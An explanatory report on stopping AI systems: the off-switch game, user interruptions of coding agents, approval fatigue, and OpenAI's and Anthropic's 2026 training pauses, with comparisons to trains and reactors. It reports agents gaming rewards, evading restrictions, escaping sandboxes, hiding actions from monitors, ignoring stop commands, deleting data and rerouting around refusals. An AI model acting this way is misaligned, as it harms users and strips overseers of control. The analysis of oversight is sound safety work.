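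In the model, exaggerating the machine's uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but reduces the value it produces. The model also assumes that the person is the machine's only source of information about U. A machine with another source might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

### What a fallible reviewer is worth

Suppose that 90% of a machine's proposed actions are worth +10 and 10% cost 50. Acting without review yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and a perfect reviewer raises this to 9. A reviewer who stops a share f of the good actions and misses a share m of the bad ones yields

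9 × (1 − f) − 5 × m

| Reviewer | Good actions stopped | Bad actions missed | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| Fallible | 20% | 10% | 6.7 |
| Overcautious | 50% | 10% | 4 |
| As error-prone as the parts managers | 47% | 50% | 2.3 |

The fallible reviewer is well worth having, even though two thirds of the stops are unneeded. Compared with a perfect reviewer, unneeded stops lose 1.8 and misses lose 0.5. Review is no longer worthwhile once the reviewer blocks half of the good actions. At that point only one in six stops is needed, which matches the stop threshold these stakes imply. If each review also took up time worth 1, the limit would fall from 50% of good actions to 39%.

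The last row uses the error rates implied by the retailer's figures. With these stakes, a reviewer with those error rates would be worse than having no reviewer. The retailer's managers may still have helped overall, because their stakes were different and varied between products.

These reviewers' error rates for good and bad actions don't depend on how much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that people err less when more is at stake. In their formula, the person allows an action of value U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means poorer judgement. With β at 10, the person allows 73% of the good actions in the example and under 1% of the bad ones, for an average value of 6.5. With β at 50, the person allows 55% and 27%, and the average falls to 3.6, below the 4 for acting without review.

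The assumption overrates reviewers, because a disastrous action can look routine to someone who has just approved 200 harmless ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption and works out the machine's best choice for any pattern of human error.

### Machines that don't always obey

If some stops are mistakes, a machine could in principle do better by ignoring them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive a series of orders from a person whose choices are good but imperfect. One always obeys, while the other uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and does whatever best fits that estimate, even if that means disobeying.

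A robot that has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of their orders does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys, and it does better whenever the person makes mistakes. The worse the person's judgement, the more the robot eventually gains, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants, because their orders are less reliable evidence of it.

The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues propose checking for missing features by having the robot obey for an initial period while recording how often its own estimate would have led it to follow a person's first order. If that rate is too low, the model is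 probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The case for obedience is even stronger for stop commands. People most need to stop a machine when it has misjudged what matters, and a machine that has done so is also likely to classify the stop as unneeded. Letting it ignore stops it considers unneeded would save some of the 1.8 lost in the example, but would risk the much larger benefit of having a reviewer.

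### Losses that an average hides

One objection to these averages is that they treat 1,000 losses of 50 as equal to one loss of 50,000. A company might absorb the small losses but go bankrupt from the large one, and no later gain can make up for a death. Algorithms left alone sometimes fail badly. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automated pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01, costing small vendors up to £100,000 each.

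The objection also applies to the field experiments. If the overrides at the car parts retailer would have prevented one ruinous mistake every 20 years, a 12-month trial would probably have measured only their yearly cost.

One reply is to keep the method and give catastrophic losses more weight. Suppose that one action in 1,000 in the earlier example also does 2,000 of extra damage, a figure that accounts for irreversibility. Acting without review then yields an average of 2 per action instead of 4, while a reviewer who stops 20% of good actions and misses 10% of bad ones yields 6.5. Review is now worthwhile until the reviewer stops 70% of good actions, up from 50%.

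The reply works only if people can agree on how much weight to give a catastrophe, and they have little data for setting that weight. Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad doesn't help. It would justify any number of unneeded stops, but it would also rule out any reviewer who ever missed a catastrophe, so the only acceptable choice would be to leave the machine switched off.

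## Users interrupting and approving AI agents

People who work with AI agents review the agents' actions many times a day. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can use tools to do things such as run code, edit files or send messages. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, who use them to write and test software.

A turn starts when the agent begins working on an instruction and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. Many agents also show approval prompts, which describe the next action and wait for the user to allow or refuse it. A refusal overrides one action before it happens, while an interruption stops the agent while it is working. Both affect a single agent, unlike a company's decision to pause all its systems.

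Most interruptions redirect the agent's work rather than stop it in an emergency. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can halt it, type a correction and let it continue. Suppose a mistaken interruption wastes half a minute and a correct one saves four and a half minutes of misdirected work. By the formula for the best stop threshold, the programmer should interrupt whenever the chance that the agent has gone wrong is above 10%. The threshold is far lower if the agent might be about to delete a customer database.

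### How often people interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published the largest study of interruptions, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026. The study compared users by how many sessions they had completed and included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
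| Sessions in which the agent ran without any approval prompts | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |

Experienced users interrupted about one turn in 11, nearly twice the rate of newer users, who interrupted about one in 20. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often, which is fair in absolute terms because about 91% of their turns still ran without interruption.

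Inside Anthropic, by contrast, employees' average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two findings are compatible because one compares people with different amounts of experience, and the other follows a single company while the agent was improving. They also use different units, so a change in the number of turns per session could affect only one of the figures.

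The fall at Anthropic most likely happened because the agent improved. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions, found that better-performing agents received far fewer corrections. But its users were simulated and could not interrupt an agent during a turn. Employees who trusted the agent more may also have watched it less closely, which would have lowered the count even if the agent had not improved.

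Anthropic lists several limits to its study. The data on interruptions comes from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software development. A programmer can test code before releasing it, so supervision may develop differently in law or medicine, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to judge whether tasks had succeeded and why people interrupted, and for privacy reasons its staff could not read the sessions to check Claude's judgments.

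### Why the rate rises with experience

Anthropic's main explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users tend to approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Simple arithmetic shows what this explanation requires. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when the agent runs without prompts, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. The overall rates would then be

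- with 20% of sessions running without prompts: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%
- with 40%: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

The switch to automatic approval could explain the whole rise only if people interrupt about 20 times as often without prompts. If the interruption rates were 3% with prompts and 13% without, the switch would raise the overall rate from 5% to 7%, which is half the observed rise. Anthropic could settle this by publishing separate interruption rates for sessions with and without prompts.

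Experienced users may also be better at noticing when an agent has gone wrong, in which case most of the extra interruptions would be needed. Or they may give it harder tasks, which call for more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may be approving its actions only because they haven't changed the setting.

Turn length is another possible cause, because the rates are per turn and a longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns lasted twice as long and the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, a rate of 5% would rise to nearly 10%. The median turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, so a per-turn rate gives equal weight to turns with very different amounts of work.

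Finally, the experienced users are an unusual group, so the study doesn't show that a given person interrupts more as they gain experience. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study must have averaged at least about five sessions a day since signing up, and people who tried the agent and gave up never became experienced users.

### Reasons for interrupting

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reasons were:

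| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The remaining 32% had less common causes that Anthropic does not list. The last three rows cover 19% of interruptions, and in those cases the agent may have been doing what the user had asked.

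The table records why people interrupted, but nobody checked what the agent would have done next. So neither the first row nor the 49% from adding the second is the share of interruptions that were needed. An agent that lacked some context might have found it in another file a minute later, and one that seemed to be hanging might have been about to finish. It is also unclear what counts as harm. Many of these interruptions prevented harm if wasted time counts, but perhaps very few did if only damage to files, accounts or other people counts.

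Part of the question of whether an interruption was needed would be easier to answer for software than for cars. Researchers could copy the files at the moment of the interruption and let the agent continue from there, a form of counterfactual replay. Because an agent may behave differently each time, running the copy 20 times would give an estimate of the probability that the interruption was needed.

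Interruption counts also leave out most of the cases in which someone should have interrupted but didn't. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions from 707 software projects, separately records "pushback", in which users correct the agent, reject its work or report that the result is broken. Much of this can happen after the agent has stopped. An interruption count could miss, for example, a session that the researchers scored 10 out of 100 for success, in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections.

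Agents can also reduce interruptions by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than interruptions did. A user who has just answered a question about which database to use has less reason to interrupt later. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, so pauses started by agents need the same scrutiny as those started by people.

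### Four kinds of user

Individual habits also affect how often people step in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete web tasks with an agent in their browser. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

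The researchers measured four things about each person. Suppose a task takes ten actions, and the agent does the first four, the user does the next two and the agent does the rest:

- frequency is the number of interventions divided by all actions, here 1 ÷ 10, or 10%
- intensity is the user's actions divided by the agent's, here 2 ÷ 8, or 25%
- position is how far into the task the user's actions come on average, here 55%
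- handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent resumes work, here 100%.

These measures separated the participants into four groups.

| Group | When they stepped in | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely, if at all | Let the agent do nearly everything |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | Tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and relatively late | Alternated with the agent |
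| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Consistently handed control back |

A low frequency can therefore come from someone who trusts the agent or from someone who gives up on it near the end. The groups are tentative because the researchers set the software to find four, which averaged only five people each. All participants were aged 20 to 30 and used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, which may have removed some of the worst failures.

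People stepped in to correct errors, free an agent stuck in a loop and deal with web pages it couldn't operate. Some stepped in because their own instructions were incomplete. For example, participants didn't realize they cared about the brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. Others stopped the agent as a precaution, especially before a mistake they couldn't undo. The paper doesn't say how common each reason was.

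Guo and colleagues also give figures for the human share of the work that are hard to reconcile. They report that participants took about 22% of the actions in assigned tasks and 16% in their own tasks, but the totals for the whole dataset, 1,476 human actions and 2,748 agent actions, imply 35%.

The researchers then trained models to predict when a user would intervene. The best one caught 22% of interventions, and half of its warnings were right. Its overall accuracy was 85.3%, but interventions were so rare that a rule that never predicted one was just as accurate. The models also learned when people did intervene, rather than when they should have. An agent that used these predictions to decide when to ask for help would ask at points where users intervene unnecessarily and miss the dangers that users miss.

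*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, also found large differences between people. The autonomy they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Developers intervened mainly when the agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. Asked when an agent should pause and check with them, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Those preferences suggest that many developers already want a lower stop threshold where mistakes are more serious.

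### Interventions in day-long research tasks

Longer tasks give people more chances to step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that these tasks "required" an intervention. OpenAI does say that its agents still need considerable human steering to succeed, but its figure measures only whether someone intervened. OpenAI might have counted a researcher who added a preference halfway through a task that was going well along with one who rescued a failing experiment.

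An ordinary rate of interruption per turn could easily produce the "over half" figure in a long task. If people interrupt 5% of turns at random, the chance of at least one interruption in a task of 14 turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. At 9%, the chance exceeds half within eight turns. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may define an intervention more broadly than Anthropic defines an interruption.

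An automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. To estimate how much the interventions helped, the company would need to let agents finish some comparable tasks without intervention. Comparing existing tasks with and without interventions would be misleading, because people are more likely to step in when a task is going badly.

A researcher can overrule an agent without pressing a stop control, by reading the results and rejecting the method. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a study of 769 task records from the development of an AI model, found that agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions while people kept most of the final decisions.

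### What a high approval rate can hide

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That could mean nearly all the proposed actions are good, or that people approve them without looking. The table shows two imaginary users who each see 1,000 prompts, 20 of them for harmful actions.

| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
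| Harmful actions refused | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harmless actions refused | 52 of 980 | 69 of 980 |
| Prompts accepted | 93% | 93% |
| Refusals that were needed | 26% | 1.4% |

The attentive user prevents 18 times as much harm as the inattentive one, but both have the same approval rate. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the user is careless.

Some approvals are probably careless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Even an attentive user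 would have trouble with that prompt, so telling people to concentrate harder would not solve the problem.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Asking users whether they still pay attention may not reveal the difference, because they may not notice when they supervise less. In interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe times when they had supervised an agent less, but had not necessarily noticed at the time.

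A company could test directly whether users are paying attention by occasionally inserting a proposal that a careful user should refuse, in a copy of the project where approving it would do no damage. It could also record how long people look at each prompt, since someone who approves a 40-line command in half a second almost certainly hasn't read it.

### Stop commands that fail

A user's stop command does not always stop an agent. In one documented case, an agent began deleting large numbers of emails from a user's inbox and continued despite repeated stop commands sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

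*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents. In 42 of them, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed. Most of these involved systems with little autonomy, such as chatbots that continued unwanted behaviour after users objected, but 17 involved systems acting largely on their own. At an Australian telecommunications company, for example, a bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

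The incidents come from public reports, which rarely cover stops that work, so these counts do not show how often stop commands fail. They suggest that lack of time is a problem at least as often as a failed stop command. In 54 of the incidents with highly autonomous systems, people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its immediate effects. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

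A typed command to stop may fail because it reaches the agent the same way as any other instruction. Wang and colleagues make this point about prohibitions that users type in advance, which an agent weighs against its other instructions. The machinery standard requires an emergency stop to take priority over every other function. An agent's stop control should meet the same requirement. It should work wherever the user is and end the program without relying on the agent to interpret a message.

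Refusing a prompt is an even weaker control. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This is useful when the user objects to one method, such as opening a file of passwords, but not when the user objects to the whole aim. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent may empty the folder instead.

People should also stop an agent sooner when its stop controls are unreliable. If a stop command takes effect immediately, the user can wait to see whether a strange action has an innocent explanation. If stopping the agent means running to another room, the user could lose 200 emails by waiting, so they have to act on weaker evidence and will make more unneeded stops.

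## AI laboratories pausing their own systems

An AI company that halts its own training can lose weeks of research, whereas a programmer who interrupts an agent usually loses a minute or two. The company also usually decides for itself when to stop and restart. OpenAI and Anthropic described about a dozen such pauses in 2026. Most followed a visible failure, but the companies hold nearly all the evidence on whether the pauses were needed.

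### What the companies stopped

Many of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Each task runs in an environment, such as a simulated computer with a faulty program to fix. Astra, which appears several times in the table, is an OpenAI model with unusually strong hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What had to happen first |
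|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: an RL run, rolled back to an earlier point | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training discarded | Changes to the environments |
| April | Anthropic: changes to RL environments | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them | About a month | Repair and re-certification |
| By early summer | OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | The model got around restrictions | Not given; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July | Tests of new safeguards |
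| July | OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face | Varied | Case-by-case clearance |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | The same attack, and Astra's possible abilities | Two weeks | Safer environments and wider monitoring |
| Summer | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | As above | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
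| From 7 August | OpenAI: some work on Astra | Astra might have critical hacking ability | Varied | A move to more secure systems |
| August | Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Its models had entered real computer systems | Resumed by 31 August | Better isolation and monitoring |
| August | Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | As above | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitor or manual review |
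| 20 September | OpenAI: RL and internal use of its frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests and repairs |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Not given | Not given |
| November | Anthropic: the start of its next model's training | No incident | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfactory progress on safety |
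| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Weak safeguards against misuse | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI's entries in the table up to August come from three of its own posts, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's come from *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The later entries come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

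Neither company stopped all its work. During OpenAI's August pause, smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). Stopping only the riskiest work makes a pause less disruptive, but the company has to know which work that is, and in the summer both companies were partly wrong. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large RL runs. Anthropic had spent the spring repairing its training environments and strengthening its security. The incidents at both companies then happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which Anthropic admits its security work had missed.

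### Deciding when to restart

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. That rating seems too low for one of the misses, a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine and did no damage only because it timed out.

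In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it restarted. It reported that the agents had found no trivial route to the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published in October, three weeks after training resumed.

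Some conditions for restarting would be hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic says it will extend its delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set "strict exit criteria" for each team, but its post doesn't list those criteria.

### Were any of the pauses unneeded?

Most of the pauses followed an incident or a failed test, so there was probably some danger, but this doesn't prove that carrying on for another two weeks would have caused harm. The faults that staff found during the pauses are further evidence of danger. Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production environments during the April freeze, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities around the time of the November delay. But the 18,000 figure doesn't separate serious vulnerabilities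 from minor ones, and the company might have found many of them without delaying a model.

An Anthropic experiment comes closest to showing what would have happened without the company's filtering of environments. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the April freeze but exaggerates the danger, because all 80 environments were faulty and most environments in normal training were not. It also can't show that the freeze was sufficient, since the summer's incidents happened after it.

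OpenAI's restrictions on Astra were more precautionary. On 7 August the company only suspected that the model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it concluded this by 1 September. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never went after forbidden targets, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of runs. This could suggest that OpenAI was too cautious, but the slowdown may have contributed to the result, because the company had strengthened Astra's training by then.

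Anthropic's November delay is the strongest candidate for an unneeded pause, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or concern about one had prompted it. The delay may still have been justified as a precaution.

Unneeded pauses certainly happen on a smaller scale. OpenAI's monitor can pause a single session of a long-running model and ask the user to review it, and the user can continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI calls the first version of these safeguards "deliberately conservative" and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of paused sessions users chose to continue. OpenAI could publish that figure, though it would only roughly indicate how many pauses were unneeded, because some users would continue when they shouldn't.

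Companies rarely call their own pauses mistaken. Anthropic did dispute one halt, but the US government had imposed it. On 12 June the company disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after an order suspending foreign nationals' access, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Officials were worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It is unknown whether anyone would have misused the models in those 18 days.

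### Late and missed stops

The companies' own accounts include several occasions when an earlier stop might have helped. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in use too long. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss, which will probably stop more sound environments. Those can return to use after a check, but a model may already have learned to cheat by the time a faulty environment is stopped.

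OpenAI staff opened a security incident on 5 July after agents' activity caused an outage. They removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, and OpenAI then resumed its cyber evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face came about a week later. OpenAI probably would have prevented it by keeping the evaluations paused until someone understood what the agents were doing, though this is much easier to see in hindsight.

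Staff noticed no warning of other dangers. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, models at OpenAI had shared an improvised message board for months before the company detected it. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that shown in the summer's incidents. Because these were failures of detection, a lower threshold for stopping would have made little difference.

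Nobody outside the companies knows how often managers refused a proposed pause, or how often staff saw a reason to stop and kept quiet. Companies can take months to disclose even the pauses they complete. Anthropic described its February rollback and April freeze in a post at the end of August. Three weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

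### What a company gains and loses by pausing

A company bears most of the cost of its own pause but only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose a two-week pause costs it $200 million, while an accident would cost it $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. Counting everyone's losses, the company should pause if the chance of an accident is above 1%, but the threshold rises to 10% if it counts only its own. If the chance is between 1% and 10%, carrying on is profitable for the company but bad for the public.

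Competition widens the gap. If a rival used those two weeks to take another $400 million of business, the company's own threshold would rise to 30%, but it would fall back to 10% if the rival paused too. Legal liability narrows the gap by making the company pay for more of the harm. Amodei wants regulation to leave that liability in place, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

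The costs are hard to establish because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic put a total on its losses. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to research, and that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" at Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

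Investors seemed not to mind when Anthropic announced its November delay, 11 days after its stock market debut. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the price had been below its initial level the week before and the company announced several other measures at the same time. A six-week delay may also reassure investors who would be alarmed by a year-long one.

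A pause can improve a company's reputation with recruits as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in it once candidates told them this. If he is right, companies have a reason to pause publicly, and perhaps to announce short pauses they would have needed for repairs anyway. Regulators who counted pauses as failures would create the opposite incentive, much as the nuclear industry feared with reactor scrams.

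### Promises to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it. It withdrew that promise in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without them. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

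The argument has some force, because a pause by the most careful developer does little good if a careless one takes its place. But companies in a close race are also the most tempted to cut corners, so the exception applies just when a promise would be most useful. The blogger thezvi also questions the premise in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's own efforts to stay ahead push others to race. If so, Anthropic is partly responsible for the competition that makes pausing alone seem futile.

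Anthropic paused several kinds of work after withdrawing the promise, so it can stop briefly without one. We don't know whether it would accept a long and expensive pause. Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," but doesn't name a test that would change his mind.

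*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he does want the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would be close to the promise that Anthropic dropped, but it would also bind the company's rivals, which would answer its objection to pausing alone. The essay proposes no values for the thresholds.

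Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period after training each new frontier model, during which it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows down slightly when he should stop the car. He imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and probably less, since older models could continue the research during each wait. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

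OpenAI has made a narrower commitment with a clearer trigger. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a stricter standard than on European railways, where a train driver only has to acknowledge a passenger's alarm to prevent automatic braking.

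The rule will produce some unneeded pauses, because half an hour is often too short to prove that nothing is wrong. It may also be too slow, because OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects the activity, so an agent could run for an hour before anyone has to stop it. Anthropic's new monitor for evaluations blocks a suspected escape before the action runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

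## How thresholds, training and incentives change the rate

Companies that pause AI training and passengers who pull a brake handle face very different rules and very different costs for an unneeded stop. "Unknown" in these tables marks a gap in the published figures.

| Case | Who may stop it | Activation rate | Needed share | Cost of resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway, 2023 | Any passenger | 1,748 pulls a year | 1.7%, by the MTA's count | About four delays per pull |
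| British trains, 2018–19 | Any passenger | One alarm per 210,000 journeys | Unknown | About 20 minutes |
| Airliner takeoffs | The captain or either pilot, depending on the airline | One per 1,800 to 3,000 takeoffs | Unknown | Minutes after a slow stop, major repairs after some fast ones |
| US reactors, manual scrams | Control room operators | One per reactor every five years | Unknown | About 11 days to reach 95% power |
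| Toyota's Georgetown plant, 1992 | Any line worker | 12 pulls per worker per shift | Unknown | Usually under a minute of a leader's time |
| Fire alarm call points | Anyone in the building | Unknown | Unknown | About £3,200 per false alarm |
| Waymo test cars, 2019 | The safety driver | At least one per 210 miles | Under 0.1%, by simulation | Seconds |
| Car parts stocking model | Managers | 48% of decisions | About 20% | Nothing stops |
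| Claude Code | The user | 5% to 9% of turns | Unknown | Usually a minute or two |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | The company | About a dozen pauses | Unknown | Days to weeks |

| Case | Stop threshold | Training | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway | Immediate danger from the train's movement | Posted instructions | $100 fine for misuse |
| British trains | Varies by operator | Posted instructions | Fine of up to £1,000 for misuse |
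| Airliner takeoffs | A list of reasons, shorter at high speed | Simulators, mostly engine failures | Unknown |
| US reactors | Written procedures and judgement | Simulators | Counts against the plant |
| Toyota's Georgetown plant | Any problem, or falling behind | Unknown | A leader comes to help |
| Fire alarm call points | Signs of fire | Unknown | Possible blame |
| Waymo test cars | The driver's judgement | Company training | A public count until 2026 |
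| Car parts stocking model | The manager's judgement | Unknown | Pressure from store owners |
| Claude Code | The user's judgement | Learning by use | Time lost or saved |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Usually an incident or failed test | Unknown | Lost research, perhaps a better reputation |

The activation rates can't be ranked, because pulling the cord at Toyota calls for help, while a scram shuts down a nuclear reactor. The shares of activations that were needed are also hard to compare, because each was estimated differently. The MTA judged its own cases, Waymo simulated collisions, and the car parts figure relies on researchers' estimates of which products would have sold.

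### A list of reasons or the person's own judgement

Airlines give pilots a list of acceptable reasons to stop, while a factory worker or a Claude Code user decides case by case. A list saves time in an emergency and gives investigators a standard for judging the decision. But it covers only the dangers its writers foresaw, so pilots' lists end with a catch-all for aircraft that are unsafe or unable to fly.

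Even trained people don't always follow the list. Above V1, an engine failure alone is not a reason to stop, and pilots practise engine failures more than any other fault. Yet van Es found that in 1980–1993, engine failures and warnings accounted for 50% of the late stops that crews should not have made. In 1994–2008 they accounted for 31%, while the share due to wheel and tyre trouble rose from 16% to 25%.

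A fixed limit may also make people react more slowly as they approach it. Van Es describes a simulator study at Cranfield in which experienced airline pilots had to stop on command at various speeds. They reacted faster as the speed rose, but more slowly again close to V1, the limit for starting a stop, which was 141 knots. The pilots were told when to stop, so the delay may have come from checking whether the rule still allowed it.

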